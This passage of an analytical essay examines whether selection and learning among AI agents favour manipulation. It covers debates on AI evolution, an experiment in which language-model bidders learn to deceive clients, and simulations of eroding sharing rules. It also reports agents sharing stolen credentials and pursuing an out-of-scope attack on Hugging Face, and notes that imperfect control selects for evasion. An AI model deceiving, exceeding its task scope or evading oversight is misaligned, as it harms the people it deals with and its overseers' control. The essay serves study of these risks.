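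Suppose agents with the looser rule earn 5% more than strict ones, and companies copy agents in proportion to their earnings. If the looser agents start as 1% of the total, they become the majority after 95 rounds of copying. Now suppose customers find out about some of the offences and drop a tenth of the looser agents each round. The ratio of looser to strict agents is then multiplied by 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945 each round, so the looser agents die out. All three conditions hold in both cases, so some variant will spread, but which one depends on who is choosing and what they can see.

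In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich mainly object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He shows that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, but his conclusion about selfishness requires *blind* selection, where nobody chooses which traits succeed. Dog breeding also meets the minimal conditions, yet for many breeds it has favoured obedience and low aggression, because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding.

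Boudry and Friederich follow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith in treating evolution as Darwinian to varying degrees. In the clearest cases, small random changes pass from parent to offspring and no one guides the outcome. With AI systems, by contrast, engineers make large, deliberate changes, companies borrow from one another's products, and people decide which systems to release. Boudry and Friederich call such systems *domesticated* because humans control their reproduction. The systems would "go feral" if they began copying themselves without supervision, and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this would be dangerous.

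Boudry and Friederich point out that market competition made flying safer. Airlines competed on their safety records because passengers cared about them, and security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing helped to bankrupt Pan Am. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate, since it has many more uses than an aircraft and its workings are more obscure, but they see no reason why either difference would favour selfishness.

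The airline example is less reassuring when agents deal with one another. A passenger who chooses an unsafe airline may die in a crash, whereas a customer who buys an agent that cheats other people's agents keeps the proceeds. Such customers will select for loyalty to themselves and may also select for skill at exploiting everyone else. Boudry and Friederich themselves note that people bred some fighting dogs to be vicious towards other animals, and that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". Domestication is therefore more reassuring about the risk that AI agents will turn on their owners than about the risk that they will manipulate their co-players.

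### Breeders and ecosystems

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, took up the argument in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. Their abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes *breeder* scenarios, in which humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from *ecosystem* scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control weakens. The researchers expect cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation in ecosystems, even among very simple programs.

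Their expectation rests partly on experiments with digital organisms. In Tierra, short programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and no one rewards them for any task. Parasites evolved that depended on other programs, and then parasites of those parasites. This conflict came from the shortage of memory and processing time, whereas GenProg's cheats exploited a target that people had set badly.

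Müller and his co-authors also doubt that breeders can stay in control. Farmers bred cows for milk and maize for large cobs, traits that don't help the organism escape, but AI developers select for intelligence, which might help an AI do so. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that imperfect control selects most strongly for whatever evades it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

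Suppose a security program deletes 99% of ordinary self-copying agents in each round but only half of those with a trick for hiding. Each round multiplies the ratio of hidden to ordinary agents by 50. If one agent in a million has the trick at the start, hidden agents make up about 11% of the survivors after three rounds and 86% after four. With a weaker program that deletes half of the ordinary agents and a quarter of the hidden ones, the ratio grows by a factor of only 1.5 per round, and hidden agents need 35 rounds to become the majority. But strict control also leaves far fewer agents alive to develop new tricks, an advantage these ratios leave out.

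In July 2026, PNAS published a commentary by Boudry, *Domesticated, not feral*, together with a reply. Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but thought the three researchers had overstated how close it was. His longer essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* examines one of their main examples, the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents, has a language model write new versions, and tests them. Boudry points out that the tests are standard coding problems chosen by people, so the system is an example of the breeder scenario despite its name.

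In the essay, Boudry also answers several of the PNAS paper's objections. Müller and his co-authors had argued that thousands of users now copy and modify openly available models, which looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replied that thousands of independent farmers bred the medieval varieties of crops, and that people are still choosing even when many of them choose for different reasons. The PNAS paper had also warned that online platforms may favour agents that hold users' attention or evade filters. To Boudry, such agents would be like cigarettes designed to be addictive, harmful because of what people wanted from them.

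In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry defended their position on three main points. First, people can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Second, deception gives a system leverage over humans, which could help it gain the ability to reproduce with inherited variation. Third, AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, in one case by exploiting weaknesses in the target computers. The researchers acknowledged that this copying did not evolve, but they thought it could make an ecosystem scenario possible.

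In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answered that breeders have always judged animals by their outward traits. He also denied that language models truly deceive. A moth's genes spread if its misleading wing patterns work, whereas a released model's future doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. In his view, these models only reproduce the appearance of deception found in human writing.

That argument works for a model whose weights never change and whose success has no effect on later models, but not for agents that learn from their results. If misleading a co-player raises an agent's reward, the next gradient step makes the agent more likely to do it again, even if the agent has no stake in its own survival.

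Both sides think that blind selection would produce dangerous agents and that nobody should release self-replicating ones. They disagree about how near that situation is, which is an empirical question. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, proposed making it measurable by checking an AI deployment for five things: whether agents can create new instances of themselves, whether changes persist from one instance to the next, what produces variation, what selects among the variants, and what access the agents have to the outside world. A system that copies itself meets the first condition, but its copies don't evolve without the next three.

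### Bidders that learned to win

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) appears to show selection for deception directly. In the experiment, language-model agents bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile listing its real abilities, costs and limitations, and its only goal was to be chosen. The client saw what the bidders said but not their profiles. After a bidding session, an agent reviewed what had happened, drew a lesson and rewrote its own instructions, but its weights stayed the same.

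The researchers tested six models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An older model, GPT-4o, played the client and also served as an auditor that compared each bid with the private profile. Some agents had explicit permission to deceive, while the instructions of others didn't mention deception. Averaged over the six models, the results were:

| | Sessions with at least one falsehood | Turns containing deception | Bids won |
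|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision, deception not mentioned | 88% | 48% | 6% |
| Before revision, deception allowed | 94% | 67% | 7% |
| After revision, deception not mentioned | 94% | 63% | 37% |
| After revision, deception allowed | 95% | 76% | 41% |

After revising their instructions, agents became more deceptive and won far more often. Ying and colleagues attribute the wins to deception, but the agents in the third row won five times as often as those in the second, with about the same amount of deception. The revised agents must have learned something besides lying more. They may have told better lies, or they may have learned what the client wanted to hear about.

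Ying and colleagues also steered some agents towards honesty and others towards deception as the agents revised their instructions. Gemini won every bid after being steered towards honesty. However, the auditor found more than five separate deceptive claims per session from the Gemini and Kimi agents steered this way, compared with about 3.7 when agents revised without steering. The agents steered towards honesty lied in a smaller share of their turns but made more false claims overall, so Gemini's wins are poor evidence that honest agents can win.

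Deceptive strategies also transferred better. When the researchers tried strategies from one scenario in nine others, deceptive Gemini and Qwen agents won every time. A Qwen agent steered towards honesty won two thirds of the time, still well above the 11% to 22% for agents that had not revised their instructions. With only nine new scenarios, the gap between the two Qwen versions was three contracts.

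Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, but their experiment doesn't test that. A test would put a rare honest agent into a population of deceivers and check whether honesty spreads. In the experiment, each agent revised its instructions only once, and no agent multiplied or died out because of its results, so the process is closer to learning within a lifetime than to natural selection.

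The experiment is also a breeder scenario, because the researchers decided that only winning mattered and had a client that couldn't check any claim pick the winner. They acknowledge that the contest leaves out long-term reputation. A client that could inspect finished work and refuse to hire a liar again would have rewarded different behaviour. The experiment is therefore good evidence that language-model agents will deceive when their instructions reward winning and no one can catch them, but it doesn't show that selection overrides a designer's choice of aim.

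### Farms that stop sharing

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) comes closer to natural selection because its agents multiply. Each agent runs a farm that grows hops or barley, and it must trade with a farm of the other kind to make beer. An agent can send its beer to humans or invest it in expansion. In every round, 40 of the 100 farms close, and the remaining farms take over the empty places with probability proportional to their investment. A new farm inherits the winning farm's "constitution", a short list of principles in plain language.

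Sharing with humans puts an agent at a disadvantage under these rules. An agent that gives away half of its beer invests half as much as a selfish one. If all farms turned over at the same time, the ratio of selfish to sharing farms would double each generation, and a selfish minority of 1% would become the majority in seven generations.

Chassang looked for constitutions that would resist this. In one, agents shared half their beer and refused to trade with farms that wouldn't commit to sharing. In another, they also refused to trade with farms that weren't equally selective about their own partners. In theory, a large population of these stricter agents is evolutionarily stable, because a rare selfish farm finds almost nobody to trade with and so can't make beer.

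The theory also shows how this protection fails. Selfish farms and sharing farms each trade only with their own kind. When selfish farms make up a fraction *u* of the population, each invests an average of *u*. Sharing farms invest half of their beer, so each invests an average of (1 − *u*)/2. The selfish farms therefore do better once *u* passes 1/3. Repeated mutations will eventually push a small population past that point. Switching back is harder, because sharing farms have the advantage only when they make up more than two-thirds of the population. By Chassang's formula, if mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions, a population of ten will consist entirely of sharing farms only 1/513 of the time.

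The simulations used a language model, gpt-6-luna, for every decision and ran for 100 rounds. Over the whole run, humans received 13.9% of the beer when all agents began as simple sharers, 21.6% when they refused to trade with farms that didn't share, and 26.7% under the stricter rule. By the last 20 rounds, humans' share had fallen to about 6% on average. Under a fourth constitution, agents were to share less with selfish partners and to relax their trading restrictions when sharing was low across the population, so that they didn't ruin themselves for a rule that few others followed. This raised humans' share over the whole run to 33.0%, but sharing still declined over time.

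Random rewriting contributed to the decline alongside selection. In each round, every farm had a one in four chance of having a randomly chosen principle rewritten. A constitution has room for ten principles, so the rule about sharing had about a 2.5% chance of being rewritten each round. At that rate, half of all lineages would have had it rewritten within 28 rounds, even if selfish farms had no advantage. The differences between constitutions are better evidence of selection, because the rate of rewriting was the same under each.

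Chassang set the criterion, making expansion the only way to multiply and deliberately leaving out human control. If people instead awarded the empty farms in proportion to the beer they received, an agent that shared nothing would never gain another farm. The simulation shows what happens to a good initial aim when something other than that aim determines which agents multiply. It can't show whether real AI agents will face such conditions, a point on which Boudry disagrees with Müller and his co-authors.

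### Ideas that spread between agents

Chassang thinks something similar has already happened in one respect. In 2026, OpenAI agents working on test tasks attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the reports he quotes, the agents had set up a message board where they exchanged stolen credentials, attack methods and interpretations of their task. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent found it and accepted its founder's mistaken idea of how the task would be scored. This agent then organised hundreds of agents to work on several approaches.

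Nothing in the reports suggests that the agents made full copies of themselves, so Chassang applies Richard Dawkins's idea of the *meme*, a unit of culture that spreads from mind to mind. On this reading, the memes were the plans on the board, which varied, persisted and multiplied. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued anyway, partly because its peers were doing it.

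People at OpenAI set the tasks and decided how to score them, but nobody decided which plans would spread on the board. Plans spread if other agents found them useful or convincing. In this respect, the plans competed like organisms in an ecosystem, even though the models were selected as a breeder selects animals. The case shows that a developer can control which models survive without controlling which ideas pass between them.

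The evidence for evolution in a stricter sense is weaker. Agents also copied accepted cheats in Vaid's experiments, and an agent can read a plan and follow it without a long history of selection. To show that selection shaped the plans, someone would have to trace them through the board's records and find that more successful versions gained more followers and passed on their changes. The agents' training also affected what could spread. One agent saw that others were breaking into Hugging Face's computers, judged it "clearly unethical" and refused to join.

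## Whether escalation continues or stops

Selection and training can both make an agent better at manipulating others, but neither guarantees that it will keep improving. Escalation is the animal model's best-known prediction, but Dawkins and Krebs listed four ways a race can turn out. One side may wipe out the other. One may reach its optimum and so keep the other from reaching its own. Both may settle where neither gains from a small change, as flowers and bees have. Or the two may cycle without settling.

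Endless adaptation may be unusual even in nature. *Reining in the Red Queen* (Vermeij and Roopnarine, 2013) analysed a simple evolutionary game with three species, and all three kept adapting in only a very small minority of possible outcomes.

### Which endings AI agents can reach

An animal lineage dies out when its members leave too few offspring, but a losing AI agent stays in use until someone withdraws it, and anyone who has kept its weights can bring it back. Extinction is therefore less final among AI agents than among animals, unless the agents copy themselves without supervision. If a company's purchasing agent loses money on every deal, the company will probably replace it, and the manipulator will then face a new co-player.

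One side can reach its optimum at the other's expense. The language-model shaper of Garcia Segura and colleagues had almost nothing left to gain from its victim, which couldn't escape because of how it learned. But this outcome lasts only until the victim's owner changes how the victim learns.

Two gradient learners can also reach a mutual local optimum, where they stop because neither can gain from a small step. Examples include pairs of LOLA agents that settle on tit for tat and the extortioners that taught each other to cooperate. But a local optimum is less secure for AI agents than for flowers and bees, because a mutation usually changes an organism slightly, whereas a developer can replace an agent's whole strategy at once.

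Cycling can arise simply because each player follows the gradient of its own reward. Suppose one player hides a coin in its left or right hand and the other guesses which, with the winner scoring 1 and the loser −1. Let *x* be the amount by which the hider's chance of choosing left exceeds one half, and *y* the same for the guesser. The guesser's expected reward is 4*xy* and the hider's is −4*xy*. With a step size of η, each gradient step changes *y* by 4η*x* and *x* by −4η*y*, so the guesser shifts toward the hand the hider favors, while the hider shifts away from the hand the guesser favors. They circle the point where both choose each hand half the time, but slowly spiral away from it because each step multiplies *x*² + *y*² by 1 + 16η².

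In *MatrixWorld*, Sun, Chang and colleagues (2023) warn machine-learning researchers against assuming that adaptation and counter-adaptation always produce stronger or more complex skills. They add that the task limits which skills can emerge, so agents that chase each other in a world without tools will never invent tool use. In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) also doubt that arms races alone can keep producing new behaviour. They point out that in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, skilled players end up with a small set of strategies that beat one another in a cycle.

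### How deeply it pays to reason

A race in mind-reading might still escalate if each side gained by thinking one step further than the other. Researchers study this with *level-k* models, in which a level-0 player follows a habit and a player at any higher level chooses the best reply to a co-player it assumes is one level below.

Suppose a level-0 hider in the coin game favours its left hand. A level-1 guesser therefore says "left". A level-2 hider expects that and uses its right hand, a level-3 guesser says "right", and a level-4 hider goes back to the left. The level-4 hider reasons four steps and makes the same move as the level-0 hider, so a level-1 guesser beats both. Deeper reasoning helps such a player only if the player is right about how deeply its co-player reasons.

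Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, simulated players that work this out from experience. Their level-0 players track how often the co-player makes each choice. Level-1 players model how a level-0 player learns, and players at higher levels also estimate the co-player's level, though they always assume it is lower than their own. Players at levels 0 to 4 played each other in every combination, in repeated games of hide and seek, which works like the coin game, and in a repeated coordination game, where both players do best by making the same choice but disagree about which choice is better. The researchers then simulated evolution, with more successful levels becoming more common.

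In hide and seek, the deeper player always did better, and only level 4 players survived evolution. Level 4 was the deepest level included, so nothing in the game seemed to stop the escalation. But the deeper player's advantage shrank as the gap in levels grew, because deeper reasoners have more to infer and predict less accurately.

In the coordination game, level-1 players with deeper partners did best, and there was no benefit in going beyond level 2. When coordination made up enough of the players' interactions, evolution settled on a mixture of levels 1 and 2. Longer games reduced the share of coordination needed. Deeper thinking carried no penalty in the model, so shared interests alone stopped the race.

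Devaine and colleagues note that their players defect at every level of mind-reading in the prisoner's dilemma, so depth made no difference there. Mind-readers that follow a different rule can do better. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that cooperates with those it infers are like itself, and cooperation emerged in the paper's evolutionary simulations.

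Mistakes can also limit the depth of reasoning. *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains* (Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) studies the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take 80% of a pot, leaving the rest to the other player, or pass. The pot starts at 0.5 and doubles with every pass. In the six-step version, players who ignore each other's motives wait for their own largest payoff. The first player always passes and the second takes the pot at the last step, so they get 3.2 and 12.8. A first player who reasons one level deep (level 1) foresees this and takes the pot at step five. Each further level of reasoning moves one of the players to an earlier step, until a level-5 first player takes the pot immediately and the players get 0.4 and 0.1.

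Saponara and colleagues gave every step of reasoning a chance of going wrong. At an error rate of 19%, which best fitted one set of experiments with people, a chain of five steps is error-free only 35% of the time. Under strong selection, level-1 players took over the population. At an error rate of 6%, which fitted another set of experiments, level 2 became the most common. The players that did best were optimists, whose errors always favoured waiting for a larger pot. In one simulation with weaker selection and three competing strategies, 60% of the population were level-1 optimists and the other 40% didn't reason at all.

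*Evolution of a theory of mind* (Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier model from the same group, with similar results. Level 2 was the most common and levels above 3 were rare, again with no penalty for deeper reasoning. However, two other plausible ways of reasoning favoured levels 0 and 1, and when the pot didn't grow, most players took it early with little or no reasoning. Reasoning depth is therefore limited in these models, but the limit depends on the game and on how the players reason.

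The error rates in both models come from human experiments, and AI agents may make fewer mistakes. If so, Saponara and colleagues' results suggest that the agents would reason more deeply than people do. But fewer mistakes don't always favour deeper reasoners. Lenaerts and colleagues compared an optimistic level-3 player with one that takes the pot immediately without reasoning. At error rates of up to about 12%, selection favoured the player that didn't reason. That player behaves just as a perfect reasoner would, and training could teach an AI agent to act in a similar way without reasoning.

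### When thinking has a price

Other models limit depth by penalizing it. In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019), each individual has a level of sophistication, and higher levels reduce its fitness. When two individuals at different levels meet, the higher one has some chance of deceiving the lower. A successful deceiver knows what its victim wants and can make the victim believe anything about what the deceiver will do. Without deception, each individual sees what the other wants and plays a best reply to the other.

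The *effective cost of deception* is the lowest ratio, across levels of sophistication, of a level's cost to its chance of deceiving someone at the lowest level. In most games where players can punish each other, the outcome with the highest total payoff is stable only if nobody could gain more than this cost by deviating from it. Everyone then stays at the lowest level, because greater sophistication brings no net gain.

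With the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs, a player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator. Suppose that moving to the next level lowers a player's payoff by 2 and lets it deceive half the time, so the effective cost is 4. A deceiver then gains 1 per match on average but has a net loss of 1, and cooperation survives. If moving up lowers the payoff by only 0.5, the effective cost is 1, and a deceiver has a net gain of 0.5. Cooperation then collapses and nothing stable replaces it. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that such a population would cycle endlessly between naive cooperation and a mixture of levels with lower payoffs.

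In rock-paper-scissors, different levels of sophistication can coexist permanently and leave everyone worse off. Suppose a win scores 1 and a loss −1. Level 2 always fools level 1, but playing at level 2 deducts 1 point per match, and playing at level 3 deducts more than 2. A population with 10% at level 1 and 90% at level 2 is then stable. Level-1 players lose nine matches in ten and average −0.9. Level-2 players win one match in ten and draw the rest, so after the deduction they also average −0.9. If nobody could deceive, everyone would average 0.

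These results rely on the assumption that sophistication lowers an agent's payoff, which Heller and Mohlin justify partly by the energy that brain tissue uses. An AI agent's owner pays for computing instead, and computing gets cheaper. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma above, a level of reasoning costs 4, lets an agent deceive half the time, and halves in price every year. Its effective cost starts at 8 and falls to 4 after one year and 2 after two, and cooperation remains stable. After three years it is 1, and cooperation breaks down even though the game hasn't changed.

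An agent's owner can also limit extra thought to the deals where it is worth paying for, whereas an animal has to feed its brain all the time. Suppose successful deception gains 2 in 99 deals out of 100 and 200 in the other one. An owner who pays 5 for extra thought in every deal loses money, because the average gain is only 3.98, but one who pays 5 only in the large deal makes a profit of 195. Escalation may therefore start in high-stakes deals long before it starts in everyday ones.

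If the reward counts only an agent's score in the game and ignores the owner's computing costs, training will favour longer reasoning whenever it raises the score even slightly. A designer who wants to limit escalation can subtract a penalty for computation from the reward, but a rival's designer may not do the same.

Cheaper computing has less effect on the other limits. Partners with shared interests would still benefit from shallow reasoning. Cheaper computing also doesn't directly give an agent more observations of its co-player, although an agent with a copy of that co-player can run the copy to generate as many observations as it likes.

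Heller and Mohlin's reassuring result also requires that players who aren't deceived always see each other's preferences. If they sometimes don't, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is unstable, however much deception lowers the deceiver's fitness. This may apply to AI agents that know only part of how a co-player works.

### Learners that expect each other to learn

Learning-aware agents have a version of level-k reasoning. A naive learner corresponds to level 0, and LOLA, which assumes a naive co-player, to level 1. A second-order LOLA agent assumes that its co-player uses LOLA, and so on. Each assumption is false when both agents use the same method. If the agents' steps converged as the order rises, each agent would be right about the other in the limit.

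*COLA* showed that this doesn't always happen. One of its examples is the Tandem game, which we can write as

V<sub>1</sub> = 2*x* − (*x* + *y*)² and V<sub>2</sub> = 2*y* − (*x* + *y*)².

Each agent is rewarded for a higher number of its own, but both are penalised for a large total. At *x* = *y* = 0.5, the slope of each agent's score with respect to its own number is zero, so naive learners stay there and score 0 each. A LOLA agent predicts that the co-player will lower its number in response to an increase, so it raises its own. The size of the increase depends on the *look-ahead rate*, the step size it expects the co-player to use. The table shows each agent's first step from this point, using the full derivative and a step size equal to the look-ahead rate.

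| Order of reasoning | Look-ahead rate 0.1 | Look-ahead rate 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (LOLA) | 0.040 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.019 | 12 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 28 |
| 4 | 0.024 | 60 |

The steps settle at about 0.025 when the look-ahead rate is 0.1, but they keep growing when it is 1, so at that rate thinking further ahead makes the agents more wrong about each other.

Willi and colleagues addressed this in *COLA* by training two neural networks to propose consistent steps, meaning each is the right response to the other. The method worked even where higher orders of LOLA diverged. However, a game can have more than one consistent pair, and two agents trained separately may not arrive at the same one. The method also requires access to the co-player's reward function and weights.

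Consistent agents also still leave good resting points, a problem in LOLA that earlier researchers had blamed on its false assumption. In the Tandem game with a look-ahead rate of 0.1, two LOLA agents end up with −0.41 each and two consistent agents with −0.20, still worse than the 0 that naive learners get. Each consistent agent correctly predicts that the other will give way a little under pressure, so both keep pressing. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the consistent agents earned close to the highest possible total but didn't learn tit for tat.

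Later methods, such as M-FOS and those of Weis and colleagues, avoid the regress by assuming nothing about how the co-player learns. The outcome then depends heavily on an agent's training partners, and Weis and colleagues' agents needed varied partners to learn to cooperate.

### Training against every ancestor

An agent's own past versions can serve as varied training partners. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used this approach to run an arms race in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Small programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer, typically 8,000 cells in a circle, and take turns executing one instruction. The aim is to crash the opponent, and a warrior can overwrite any cell, including the opponent's code. Some warriors scatter crash-causing instructions through the memory, some copy themselves, and some search for the opponent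 before attacking.

A warrior earns points for as long as it survives, and earns them faster once its opponents are dead. In a two-warrior fight, a warrior that kills its opponent halfway through gets 1.5 points and the opponent gets 0.5. GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model from 2025, wrote new warriors and modified existing ones. The search sorted them by how many processes they started and how much memory they used, and kept the best of each kind. The search produced weaker warriors without this sorting.

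In the first experiment, the researchers ran a separate search for a program to beat each of 294 warriors written by people. Together, the resulting programs beat or tied with 283 of the 294, but on average each program beat or tied with only 27.9% of them. Each was specialized in beating one opponent, much as the adversary that beat KataGo did poorly against other Go programs.

The second experiment ran for many rounds, starting separately from each of 96 human warriors. In each round, the researchers searched for a new champion that could defeat the earlier ones, which stayed unchanged. They tested the champions against 317 human warriors, and later champions generally beat or tied with more of them. One of the best warriors it produced beat 80% of the human warriors and tied with another 4%.

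The 96 lineages also became more alike in which opponents they did well against, although their code remained as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this with convergent evolution, in which unrelated animals evolve similar eyes or wings. The trend was weak and showed up only across many runs. They estimate that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

Within each lineage, behaviour changed less and less from round to round, but this is poor evidence that arms races slow down by themselves. The latest champion is one of two opponents in the second round and one of ten in the tenth, so each new champion changes the task less than the one before. The similarity between separate lineages is more informative because it wasn't built into the method.

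Training each new champion against up to ten predecessors, instead of only the latest, also reduced cycling. It produced 77% fewer sets of three champions in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first.

Rock-paper-scissors shows why training against past champions slows the cycle of strategies but doesn't stop it. A player that trains only against the latest champion goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. A player that has to face both rock and paper does best with paper, which beats rock and ties with paper, whereas scissors would beat paper but lose to rock. Scissors becomes the best choice only after paper has been champion several times. The cycle can't stop, because no single move beats all the others. Core War programs can combine several tactics, so a long list of opponents can also favour an all-rounder.

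Animals in the wild can't face opponents from the distant past. A female splitfin, for example, never meets the males that courted her distant ancestors, so a lure that disappeared long ago may work again if it returns. Biologists can revive some ancestors from frozen stocks in the laboratory, and AI developers can routinely save old versions of their agents and run them again.

Training against old versions protects an agent only from the kinds of attack those versions use, so a new adversary could still beat the Go program that Tseng and colleagues had repeatedly repaired. Attackers can also practise against an agent's saved versions, as they did with KataGo's.

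Core War is also only indirect evidence about manipulation. A warrior that overwrites its opponent's code changes what the opponent does, but the opponent doesn't learn from this and can't choose whether to respond. The warriors can't reach a bargain that benefits both, because the points available in a fight are fixed. The language model didn't need mind-reading either, because it modified each warrior without seeing how that warrior's fights had gone. A closer test would save earlier manipulators and targets, let both sides keep learning, and allow the targets to leave the interaction.
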